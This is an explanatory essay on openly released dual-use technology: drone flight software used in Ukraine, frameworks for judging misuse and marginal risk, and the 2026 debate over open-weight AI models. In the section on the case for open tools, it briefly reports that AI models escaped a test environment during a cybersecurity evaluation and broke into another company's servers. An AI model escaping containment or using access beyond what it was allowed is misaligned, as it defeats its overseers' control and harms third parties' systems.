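# Open release of dual-use technology: why hobbyists and attackers use the same tools, and how policy responds

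## What dual use means and why the tools overlap

A dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses. Examples include cars, hobby drones, common chemicals, computer programs and AI models. Most people who have them use them for work, travel or fun, but a few use them to hurt others, often without modifying them. Open release means publishing a design, a program or a model so that anyone can copy, run and change it. It has given students, hobbyists and small firms tools that only large organisations used to have, and it has given attackers the same access. Governments, companies and volunteer developers disagree about how to respond. The question became more pressing after 2022, when hobby drones turned into everyday weapons in Ukraine.

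### Two meanings of the term

In export law, "dual use" has a narrower meaning and covers goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Reppy's *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Age of Uncertainty* traces that idea to the Cold War. In 1949 the US Congress passed the Export Control Act, its first recognition that such controls had to continue in peacetime. The same year, the United States and its allies set up a committee in Paris, CoCom, to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. According to Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, the Senate report on the 1949 act called for close scrutiny not just of arms but also of industrial materials with "direct or indirect military significance", which could include a great deal of ordinary trade.

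The term "dual use" dates from at least 1985, when a US government paper, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, used "Dual-Use Products" in a table title. Two recent papers date it later. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, credit a US congressional office with coining it in the 1990s, and Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, found no use earlier than 1993.

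The broader meaning of dual use, in which the harmful use need not be military, owes much to biology. The US National Research Council's 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma" for beneficial research whose results someone could misuse to cause harm, according to *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015). Earlier policy had focused on equipment and materials, but after 2004, according to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, concern shifted to research itself. The broader meaning fits cars, drones and AI models better than the legal one does, because the feared attacker is often a civilian without military backing.

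Some scholars would drop the term "dual use". *The limits of dual use* argues that it assumes a clean line between civilian and military life that no longer exists, and that regulators should instead name the harmful uses they want to prevent. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens accept the term as a description and a legal category, and object only when people treat it as a moral verdict.

### From secret to freely copyable

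Openness comes in degrees. At one end, a design never leaves the laboratory or firm that made it. A slightly more open owner lets outsiders use the technology without handing it over. For example, customers can use a closed AI model only through the owner's service, and the owner can refuse a request or cut off an account. An owner may also give the technology to a few people after checking who they are, or publish a paper but withhold the code. At the other end, the owner puts everything in a public code repository, where anyone can copy it.

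An open-weight model sits near that far end. Its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machine and train it further. The developer may still withhold the training data, so "open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". In a staged release, the developer moves along the range in steps, leaving time to watch for misuse and prepare defences. Righetti and Boulanin give OpenAI's language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as an example.

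Openly released technology can still be hard to use. Righetti and Boulanin point out that, without testing and documentation, even people with technical expertise may struggle to reuse published code and data, and that a theoretical paper is less "misuse ready" than a mature software package. The clear manuals and reliable defaults that help beginners use hobby projects therefore also make those projects practical for anyone else.

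Cars, hobby drones and open-weight models differ in how much of each a person can copy. Factories build cars one at a time, dealers sell them, and in most countries a driver needs a licence and a number plate. A person can copy only part of a hobby drone, because someone has to make and ship its motors, frame and battery, while the software that flies it may be free to all. An open-weight model consists entirely of information. Running it takes a computer, sometimes an expensive one, but copying it costs almost nothing, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

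### Why hobbyists and attackers end up with the same tools

Most of these tools do something very general. A truck carries a load, a drone moves a small mass through the air, and a language model writes text and code. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* calls all technologies "potentially dual use", and Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens give the example of medieval bowmen, who both hunted and went to war. Wallerstein and Snyder describe a Cold War case in which Western companies built the Soviet Union a complete truck factory on the Kama River. Evidence emerged around 1979 that the Soviets had used its trucks to support the invasion of Afghanistan. No redesign would have let the trucks haul grain but not ammunition. The same holds for AI. According to press reports that Righetti and Boulanin cite, both the US and the Chinese military have used Llama, a family of models that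 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released for download.

A warhead's purpose is obvious, but a drone's frame, motors and software do not reveal how it will be used. Holybro, which makes electronics for hobby drones, states in its *Code of Conduct* that it will not sell its products "when the intended use is for integration into weapons". That rule depends on the buyer's intent, which the buyer can lie about. Software developers face the same difficulty earlier in the process. The volunteers behind ArduPilot, a free autopilot program for drones and other vehicles, have written guidelines telling AI coding assistants that contribute to the project never to generate code that supports weaponization. The instruction works when a request mentions a weapon, but a request for steadier flight in wind reads the same whoever sends it.

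Price and skill matter too. David Hambling, a journalist who specialises in military technology, traces the history of the consumer drone in CTC Sentinel (2025), a counterterrorism journal. In 2013 the Chinese company DJI sold its first Phantom, a small four-rotor helicopter with a camera, for $629, or $867 in 2025 money. It could fly for 15 minutes, up to 300 metres from its pilot. DJI's Mavic 4 Pro of 2025 costs under $2,500, flies for 51 minutes and has a control range of more than 20 miles. DJI's best camera drone has therefore become more expensive but far more capable. Comparable military drones cost about ten times as much. Racing drones, which lack most of the sensors and automatic controls, are much cheaper, and people can now assemble one for less than $500.

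Beginners also need less skill than they used to, though this varies by drone. The Phantom's autopilot held it still even in wind, so a new owner could start filming at once, whereas a racing drone still takes practice. Nobody designed these improvements for criminals or armies, but a better, cheaper battery benefits smugglers as well as surveyors and wedding photographers.

Finally, hobbyists publish parts lists, code, wiring advice and repair videos because they rely on each other, rather than a manufacturer, to keep the hobby going. Costa, in *How open knowledge in cyberspace fuels drone weaponization*, reports that one site, DIY Drones, has over 80,000 members. The Linux Foundation's *Drone & Flight Controller Firmware* page lists 28,235 contributors across ten open projects for drone and radio-controlled vehicle software. Someone who wants to build a drone can therefore start from years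 of other people's work. In Ukraine, this became a way to supply the army. Hambling describes a programme, Victory Drones, that teaches civilian volunteers to assemble drones from parts they can order online. One volunteer might make ten a month.

### How hobby flight software went to war

Two free programs, Betaflight and ArduPilot, matter most here. Volunteers maintain Betaflight, which is flight software for people who race drones or fly acrobatics with them. These pilots wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, so the craft are called first-person-view, or FPV, drones. Betaflight very quickly turns the pilot's stick movements into motor speeds. ArduPilot is older and can fly a planned route with little help from a pilot, which suits mapping, farming, and search and rescue.

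Both armies had used small drones for scouting from early in the war. Euromaidan Press (2024) traces their use as weapons to July 2022, when Vladyslav Ovcharenko of Ukraine's 93rd Brigade armed a racing drone from an online shop and flew it into a hut where Russian soldiers were sheltering. According to Hambling, other soldiers who had flown FPV drones for fun before the war made similar conversions, first by the dozen and then by the thousand. Ukraine planned to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Hambling quotes an estimate from RUSI, a British defence institute, that small drones of all kinds accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged and destroyed in the war.

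Attack drones use racing software as well as racing hardware. Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian makers of attack drones now use Betaflight widely. In the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *How software modifications affects drone warfare*, a Swedish master sergeant finds that an overwhelming majority of the drones on both sides depend on open-source software such as Betaflight and ELRS, an open radio link between the pilot's handset and the drone. Because the code is public, both sides have also rewritten it. One Russian group that began by collecting donations for army units started issuing its own version of ELRS in 2024, and later one of Betaflight, and released updates every month or even every two weeks as reports came in from the front. The master sergeant counted at least 25 Russian variants, of which about four received regular updates during 2025. Ukrainian engineers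 have also made their own versions, which GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes as remarkably resistant to Russian jamming.

ArduPilot became famous on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with small drones in an operation called Spider's Web. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reports Ukraine's claim that 117 drones damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, including bombers that carry cruise missiles. Outside estimates are lower. Five days after the raid, Weaver (2025), in *Walking Into Spiderwebs*, put the confirmed minimum at 13 aircraft. CEPA, a policy institute, cites open-source estimates of at least 22, and the US figure was about 20 hit, ten of them wrecked, according to Hamill (2025), in *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*.

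The drones used in Operation Spider's Web very probably ran ArduPilot. Chatham House states this as fact, as does Kateryna Bondar in CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops small drones, is more careful and writes that the released footage "suggests" it. Chris Anderson, one of the project's founders, had no doubts when he saw the footage. "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago," he wrote in a comment quoted in 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. His co-creator Jason Short added that he had "just wanted to make flying robots".

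Free software saved a state intelligence service the work of writing an autopilot, but the rest of the operation still needed that service. Bondar puts the cost of each drone at $600 to $1,000, a tiny fraction of the price of a bomber, yet she credits the result chiefly to organisation, reconnaissance and logistics. The planning reportedly took more than 18 months. Weaver saw no evidence for claims that the drones were fully autonomous, and he thinks human operators took over for the final approach.

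ArduPilot's developers had anticipated this and tried to stay out of it. Since January 2018 their code of conduct has required them "not [to] knowingly support or facilitate" the weaponization of systems that use the program (ArduPilot, 2018). The code applies only to the developers, so an army that downloads the software has not agreed to it. In a discussion on the project's forum, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a team member conceded that people were already using ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts. He wrote that the team could do little beyond refusing to support or advertise such projects, and that the border between rescue equipment and a weaponized version can be thin.

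Military use is not necessarily harmful use or misuse, as Righetti and Boulanin point out. In a shorter article for IEEE Spectrum, they acknowledge that open tools have arguably empowered Ukrainians to defend their country. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens give a military example that is hard to object to, a scanner that checks soldiers for brain damage after an explosion. Whether a particular strike is legitimate depends on who carries it out, against what target and under what law. A Betaflight volunteer may support one army and despise the other, but both have the same code, and extremists who plot with drones can get it too.

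### Rules on tools and rules on acts

Restricting a dual-use tool affects everyone who has it. If a government restricted open flight software because of Spider's Web, it would burden racers, university laboratories, rescue teams and the operators who fly blood between London hospitals, an example Amanda Brock gives in her interview with Hamill. Brock, who runs OpenUK, a body that promotes open technology, compares such a restriction to banning knives after a knife attack. She says open-source licences do not restrict who uses the code or for what. She argues that lawmakers should judge particular uses instead, and that existing law already covers most of them. The restriction might also fail to stop attackers, since anyone who already had the code could keep using it.

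Her alternative has its own weakness, because laws against murder, sabotage or flying a drone into an airliner's path usually take effect only after someone has broken them. The police can sometimes step in sooner, since attempts and conspiracies are also crimes, but then they need evidence of intent, and possession of a car, a drone or a downloaded model provides very little. The threat of punishment prevents some attacks, but it has less effect on a driver who steers into a crowd expecting to die, or on a foreign army.

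Intermediate measures, such as the identity checks that Righetti and Boulanin suggest for access to the riskiest robotics code, also put some burden on lawful users to make misuse harder. How much burden is reasonable depends on what the tool lets an attacker do. Societies accept punishment after the fact for most crimes that people commit with cars and knives, even though some of those crimes are terrible. If one misuse of a published tool could kill thousands, punishing the attacker afterward would be poor protection.

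## Telling accessible tools from dangerous capabilities

How easily someone can get a tool and how much harm they can do with it are separate questions. The deadliest tools have mostly been the hardest to get, partly because governments have worked to keep them so, but they need not be. Almost any adult can get a car, and driving it into a crowd may kill several people, or dozens, while hardly anyone can get a nuclear weapon, which can destroy a city. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Concluding Observations*, which compares nuclear, biological and information technology, notes that anyone with a computer can in principle develop a cyber weapon, and that all but the most advanced are far easier and cheaper to produce than nuclear or biological ones.

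| | Limited harm from one attack | Very large harm from one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to get | Cars, kitchen knives, hobby drones | A downloadable AI model that could guide a beginner to a pandemic pathogen (feared, not known to exist) |
| Hard to get | Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles | Nuclear weapons; weapons made from highly lethal pathogens |

The missiles show that a scarce weapon does not necessarily cause mass casualties. Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, describes how Afghan fighters shot down three Soviet helicopters with four Stingers in 1986. The Stinger came out of a closed government programme, yet each missile could destroy only one aircraft. A tool from the left-hand column can do enormous damage if people use it often enough, as small drones have in Ukraine.

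Most of the argument about open release concerns whether any technology belongs in the upper right-hand cell yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is much weaker evidence than showing that the models provide it. To place a technology in the table, analysts need a way to judge what it actually lets people do.

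### Tucker's criteria

Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, proposed a method for assessing dual-use technologies in *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), a collection of studies he edited. His team scored each technology high, medium or low on two sets of criteria. To judge the risk of misuse, they looked at how accessible the technology was, how easy it was to misuse, how much harm misuse could do and how soon it might happen. To judge governability, or how well controls could work, they looked at the technology's maturity, how many scientific disciplines it combined, whether it was mainly hardware or information, how fast it was advancing and how far it had spread around the world. Michael Moodie reviewed the book in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*.

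Accessibility and ease of misuse are separate entries on that list because a laboratory method can be free to read online and still be too hard for most people who try it. Tucker (2011), in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*, distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and pass on, from tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing the work, often beside someone who already has it. Published information therefore provides a capability only to readers who have the necessary skill or can get it. Much of the dispute over AI and biology is about whether a model that answers questions can supply some of that skill. Researchers try to measure this in uplift trials.

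The team applied the criteria to 14 current technologies. Only chemical microprocessing devices, miniature equipment that controls reactions very precisely, scored high on both risk and governability, so Tucker and his co-author Kirk Bansak made them the first priority for new controls. Five others, including viral genome synthesis, had a mix of high and medium scores. The method deliberately favours technologies that regulation can affect, so a very dangerous technology may rank below a less dangerous one that is easier to control. Open-weight models would score low on governability because they are pure information, improve quickly and cross borders instantly.

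Moodie admires the rigour of the case studies but doubts that another equally expert group would have given all the same scores. That matters because Tucker and Bansak wanted a new government office to set priorities this way. Moodie also objects to the method's assumption that somebody intends to misuse the technology. One of the book's own historical chapters describes how the insecticide Amiton became a military nerve agent only after a network of officials and companies worked to turn it into one. Tucker assumed intent because judging the motives of unknown groups is mostly speculation, but his method therefore gives little indication of how often anyone will try to misuse a technology.

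### Why attackers choose cheap and mature tools

In *Power to the People* (2020), the international security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that attackers rarely use the newest technology and instead find unexpected purposes for technology already in wide use. As Hammes summarises her list, they look for weapons that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and effective. It also helps if a weapon works in many settings, combines well with other technologies and has symbolic force. A group with little money and no test range has good reason to prefer a product whose faults other customers have already found.

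Cronin's *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), an article that draws on the book, contrasts closed and open periods of innovation. In closed periods, states develop rare and expensive weapons behind security clearances, while in open periods, companies sell new technology to everyone and hobbyists experiment with it. She argues that we are now in an open period, and that the closest precedent is the late nineteenth century, when people could buy chemicals and explosives by post. As a result, she argues, private individuals can now do things that once took an army, less competently but "good enough to kill".

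Cronin's main historical example is dynamite. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867, and engineers and miners around the world wanted it. In Oregon it sold for 36 cents a pound. Revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II with it in 1881, and anarchists copied the method in hundreds of bombings. According to Hammes, each success drew new recruits to the movement. Of the 1,291 bombings in Cronin's data, the great majority were within 150 miles of a factory making high explosives. A circle that wide covers a good deal of industrial Europe, so this is only modest evidence that supply drove the attacks. The AK-47 fits her account less neatly because it was a military rifle from the start, but it too spread among insurgents once factories in several countries had made it cheap and common.

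Ruth Howes, who reviewed the book for the American Physical Society, called its conclusion the weakest part. She thought Cronin did not make a strong case there that terrorists can really carry out attacks with new technologies, and she found the list of traits the most valuable part of the chapter. The theory best explains which tools attackers will try. It accounts for why they often use cars and drones and rarely use anything exotic, but a tool's popularity with attackers does not show how much less effective they would be without it.

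Attackers' preference for mature tools is some reassurance about new ones, but perhaps not for long. Fourteen years passed between Nobel's patent and the tsar's death. By 2017, only four years after DJI's first Phantom, Islamic State could fly 70 drone missions against Iraqi forces in a day. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), so a new AI capability can soon be free to download.

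### The misuse chain and the cost to lawful users

Even when a capability is dangerous, restricting it may be the wrong remedy. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, divide misuse into a sequence called the misuse chain. Someone acquires the capabilities, which include the AI system and anything else the plan requires, such as chemical ingredients or convincing social media accounts. That person carries out the misuse, it causes harm, and others respond. Governments and companies can restrict the capabilities, limit the harm as it spreads, or respond afterwards. With political disinformation, for instance, a developer can try to stop its model from writing it, a social network can limit how many people see it, and the authorities can pursue those responsible.

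Controls on capabilities come early, when the user's intent is hardest to see. A developer cannot easily tell whether someone asking how to break into a network is a criminal or a security consultant, whereas a court knows what the person went on to do. For this reason, Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer intervening at later stages, as societies mostly do.

Anderljung and Hazell call the conflict between stopping misuse and sparing lawful users the misuse-use tradeoff, and suggest estimating it with two ratios:

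Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on the misuses caught ÷ average effect on the uses caught)

Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented divided by the legitimate value lost. A result above 1 favours the restriction, before counting the cost of running it. Suppose a service has 10,000 legitimate uses worth 1 unit each and 10 misuses that do 100 units of harm each. The value ratio is 0.1. Shutting the service down blocks all misuse and all legitimate use, so the targetedness ratio is 1 and the product is 0.1. Society loses 10,000 units of value to prevent 1,000 units of harm. A filter that blocks half the misuses and 1 per cent of the legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 50. The product is then 5, with 500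 units of harm prevented for 100 units of value lost.

Real filters are often much worse than that one. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a filter on an image generator might reject any request containing "breast stroke" yet accept one for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. A phishing email, written to trick its reader into giving up a password, can look like ordinary marketing. Telling AI-written text from human writing is a simpler task, but an OpenAI classifier caught only 26 per cent of the AI text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the human text.

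Three conditions strengthen the case for restricting a capability anyway. They are factors to weigh, since few cases satisfy all of them perfectly.

1. Action at the later stages would not be enough. States try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons because defending against one is so difficult.
2. The harm is large. It may outweigh the benefits, as with an app built to undress people in photographs, or it may be so severe in absolute terms that even a very useful technology deserves expensive precautions.
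3. The restriction barely affects legitimate users. Hidden marks in AI-generated images are an example, because they help platforms trace abuse and leave the pictures usable.

Drug discovery shows how the conditions combine. In 2021 two researchers took a program that normally searches for safe medicines and set it to look for toxic molecules. Within hours it listed more than 40,000, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents. Defending the public against a chemical attack is hard and the harm could be severe, so Anderljung and Hazell would offer such programs only through a service that blocks highly toxic results and lets approved researchers apply for access. They think controls on making the chemicals probably matter more, because the molecules have to be made before they can hurt anyone.

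Open release makes the third condition much harder to meet. Filters, usage logs and account bans all depend on the developer running the model. Users who have their own copy can often disable built-in limits easily, as they could with the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. A developer can still shape the model before publishing it, for example by leaving sexual images out of its training data. After release, few precise controls remain, and the choice is close to all or nothing.

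### The marginal-risk framework

If withholding the whole model is the main option left, the benefit of doing so depends on what attackers could manage without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework around that comparison. They define marginal risk as the extra risk that open models bring compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Their assessment has six steps, and they work through it for fake sexual images of real people:

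1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups making images of people they know or of public figures.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had generated over 100,000 sexualised images of women with earlier techniques.
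3. Describe the existing defences. Social networks can remove the images, and a non-profit organisation coordinates removals across platforms.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can adapt an open model to produce images of a specific person, and then people without technical skill can use the adapted version. There were already several documented cases with real victims.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so recalling them is not feasible, but platforms can act against versions tailored for abuse and against the images themselves.
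6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Models already released will remain available for misuse however safe later ones are, and images can circulate on encrypted services that nobody moderates.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk in this case. For a different threat, the automated search for software flaws, they found in early 2024 that the added risk was low because attackers already had good tools, there was no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. This finding assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attackers and defenders, which Shevlane and Dafoe had earlier treated as unstable, would not change dramatically. Bengio and colleagues have since reported growing evidence of AI in real cyberattacks, so anyone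 relying on the 2024 finding would need to redo the analysis.

The framework also showed that little of the debate had compared open models with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six did not fully cover the framework's six steps. On their own, those six studies could not show that open models had made society less safe, though they were not necessarily wrong. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

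Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a low marginal risk does not settle whether to publish. Their method does not weigh the risk against the benefits of release, and it cannot account for unforeseen threats. It also assesses a model at one moment, although people keep adapting a published model for years. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends new tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's training, the tools it can use or how it is released.

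### Working out the added harm

A simple formula captures the central comparison:

added harm = attempts × (success rate with the release − success rate without it) × harm per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows the same order in much greater detail, first estimating the risk without AI and then estimating how AI changes each part of the scenario. All the numbers below are invented to show how the arithmetic works. Attempts are per year and harm is in deaths.

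| Invented case | Attempts | Rise in success rate | Deaths per success | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free car design | 10 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Free drone software | 10 | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 | 10 | 10 |
| AI help with a pathogen, higher estimate | 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| AI help with a pathogen, lower estimate | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 1,000,000 | 5 |

In the first row, attackers with cars kill 50 people a year (10 × 0.5 × 10), more than attackers with drones do, but publishing a car design adds nothing to that total because every attacker could already get a car. The deaths may be a good reason to put barriers around pedestrian streets, but they are not a reason to suppress the design.

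In the pathogen rows, one attempt every ten years, with a rise of half a percentage point in the chance of success, adds 500 deaths a year on average, fifty times as many as the drone software. If the rise were a hundred times smaller, it would add 5 deaths a year, half the drone figure. Which release is more dangerous therefore depends on the size of that rise, which would be extremely hard to measure.

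Even on the higher estimate, the release would cause only one additional successful attack in about 2,000 years. A decade without one is likely on either estimate, so it would be almost no evidence that the release was safe. Experiments would have to be very large to detect such small risks. If nobody could succeed without the model, researchers would need to watch about 600 independent attempts with it fail to rule out a success rate of 0.005 with 95 per cent confidence, and about 60,000 to rule out a rate of 0.00005. No one can run experiments like that with real pathogens, so trials use safer tasks that represent only part of the work.

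Some risks are easier to estimate than others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses expected harm as its basic measure and separates the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen anyway. It could calibrate its estimates for cyberattacks with incident records and tests on simulated networks, but it found the evidence for biology too thin to support a number. When the evidence is that thin, a single figure for added harm is misleading, and a range such as 5 to 500 better reflects the uncertainty. Wrongly publishing a model is also harder to correct than wrongly withholding it, because the developer cannot take it back. A withheld model can still be published later, though the benefits in the meantime are lost.

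Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from sharks. In the table, the drone software triples the success rate and adds 10 deaths. If an attacker's chance of making a pathogen rose from 1 in a million to 51 in a million, it would be 51 times as high, but the increase would add only 5 deaths.

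The formula so far assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If a release also attracts new attackers, the calculation has to compare two whole situations:

added harm = (attempts with the release × success rate with it − attempts without × success rate without) × harm per success

Suppose the free drone software increases attempts from 10 to 30 a year. The added harm becomes (30 × 0.15 − 10 × 0.05) × 10 = 40, four times the earlier figure. A release can also do harm without making any attacker more capable. If the car design inspired two more attempts a year, it would add (12 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5) × 10 = 10 deaths. Cronin's account of dynamite suggests this effect is real, since well-publicised bombings encouraged more of them. Some of the new drone attackers, however, might otherwise have used a car. In these invented figures, an attempt with a car kills five people on average and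 one with a drone kills 1.5, so each person who switched would do less harm, even though the number of drone attacks would rise.

### Whether small additions add up

Marginal risk has become the usual standard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a "high-level consensus" that it was the right way to judge the risks of greater openness. The consensus is weaker than it sounds, because people can compare a model with different things. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list human performance without AI, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the 2026 edition of the safety report warned that such comparisons can mislead without a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

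The most serious objection concerns the choice of baseline, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If ten successive releases each raised the success rate of a pathogen attack by 0.0005, then under the earlier invented figures each would add 50 deaths a year, and together they would add 500. A rule that permits up to 100 added deaths a year would pass all ten if developers compared each model only with the one before it. If they compared each with the world before the first release, the third would break the rule. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and finds that AI developers are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls it a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that people may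 gradually come to see an intolerable risk as normal.

Open release makes the problem worse because published weights stay available. A company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, which lowers the baseline for judging new models again, but each open release raises that baseline permanently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects comparisons between a developer's new open-weight model and its previous one as a "slippery slope".

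Competition also puts pressure on safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to competitors' models when assessing marginal risk. Anthropic and OpenAI said they might relax their safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones. They reasoned that this would add little risk because attackers could use the rival's model instead. Williams and colleagues reply that this reasoning holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both together. They think attackers probably would gain something from using both, because models have different strengths. They also compare the developers to an airline, and doubt that a regulator would let an airline cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

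A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* goes further and treats the idea of marginal risk as an excuse. It asks whether anyone would accept the same reasoning from a laboratory whose poor security gave it a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. The comparison is strong for accidents, because a second careless laboratory roughly doubles the danger, but weaker for deliberate misuse. If one free model already gives an attacker everything a second would provide, releasing the second may add very little danger, and blocking it would deprive lawful users of it for almost no gain in safety.

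Marginal risk therefore remains the right measure of what withholding a particular release would achieve, but it cannot show whether total risk has become intolerable. Judging that also requires a fixed limit on total risk, with every release measured from the same starting point. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

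Such a limit would be difficult to run. Total risk is harder to estimate than a difference between two models, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because catastrophes are rare and evidence about them is poor. Someone would also need the authority to add up the effects of many companies' releases and to refuse the next one, even if its contribution were small and rivals had already used up the allowance. Once open-weight models had pushed the total past the limit, refusing further releases would keep it from rising but wouldn't lower it. That would require action elsewhere in the misuse chain, by restricting the materials an attacker still needs or strengthening the defences of the people at risk.

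## The case for open tools and punished misuse

One response to dual use is to leave tools open and act against the people who do harm with them. Hobbyists, free-speech lawyers and gun-rights groups have defended this approach for decades, and in July 2026 many of the largest American technology companies applied much of the same argument to AI models. The argument has five steps, and each holds better for some technologies than for others.

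### The argument step by step

Nearly everyone who owns a general-purpose tool uses it lawfully, so restricting it mainly affects people who would never have misused it. One example is the 3D printer, which builds solid objects from digital designs. Lieb (2026), in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, quotes a trade association's estimate that there were about 30,000 worldwide in 2012 and that there are more than 3 million now. People use them to make toys, artificial limbs and aircraft parts, and a few use them to make guns.

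The few people who would misuse a tool can often get what they want some other way, so leaving it open may add little risk. Someone who cannot print a pistol may be able to buy or steal one, and someone who cannot download this year's AI model can still run last year's. But people who make this argument tend to picture a determined attacker. Plenty of criminals are lazy or incompetent, and a modest obstacle deters some of them.

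Restrictions also favour large suppliers, because a company with a legal department can afford licences and inspections more easily than a volunteer project can. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that a ban on open-weight models would give a small group of American firms "a legally protected moat". Society would then depend heavily on those firms' security, which is imperfect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Stout thinks the leading laboratories should show that they can contain their own systems before asking for restrictions on other people's.

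Open release also lets outsiders inspect a tool. When a program is public, anyone can read its code, find faults and send in fixes, which is how much of the software behind the internet is maintained. This argument applies less well to AI. Researchers can probe an open-weight model in ways that a closed service would not allow, but they can't read its billions of numbers as they would read a program. Even if a developer fixes a dangerous fault and publishes a better version, attackers can keep using the old one.

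If all this is right, the law should apply only after a harmful act, or at least a provable attempt at one, so that it penalizes the offender instead of every owner of the tool. Stout adds that companies selling access to models are often best placed to catch abuse, because they see the accounts, payments and pattern of requests. He is thinking mainly of rivals who copy a closed model by collecting its answers. No such records exist for a downloaded model, so the police would have to work backwards from the crime.

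### The July 2026 letter

The US government came close to this position on AI two years earlier. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, reviewed 332 public comments for *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open-weight models nor showed that restrictions would never be appropriate. It advised the government to collect evidence, judge it against thresholds set in advance, and be ready to limit access if the risks grew. The agency recognized that, under this plan, the evidence for a restriction might arrive only after someone had released the dangerous model. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025.

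The current statement of the case is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, when the government was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. The 25 original signers included the chipmaker Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), the letter had 235 signers by 2 August, and Amazon and OpenAI had joined. A later copy on Microsoft's website carries about 270 names, including Google's. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the letter's claims about security.

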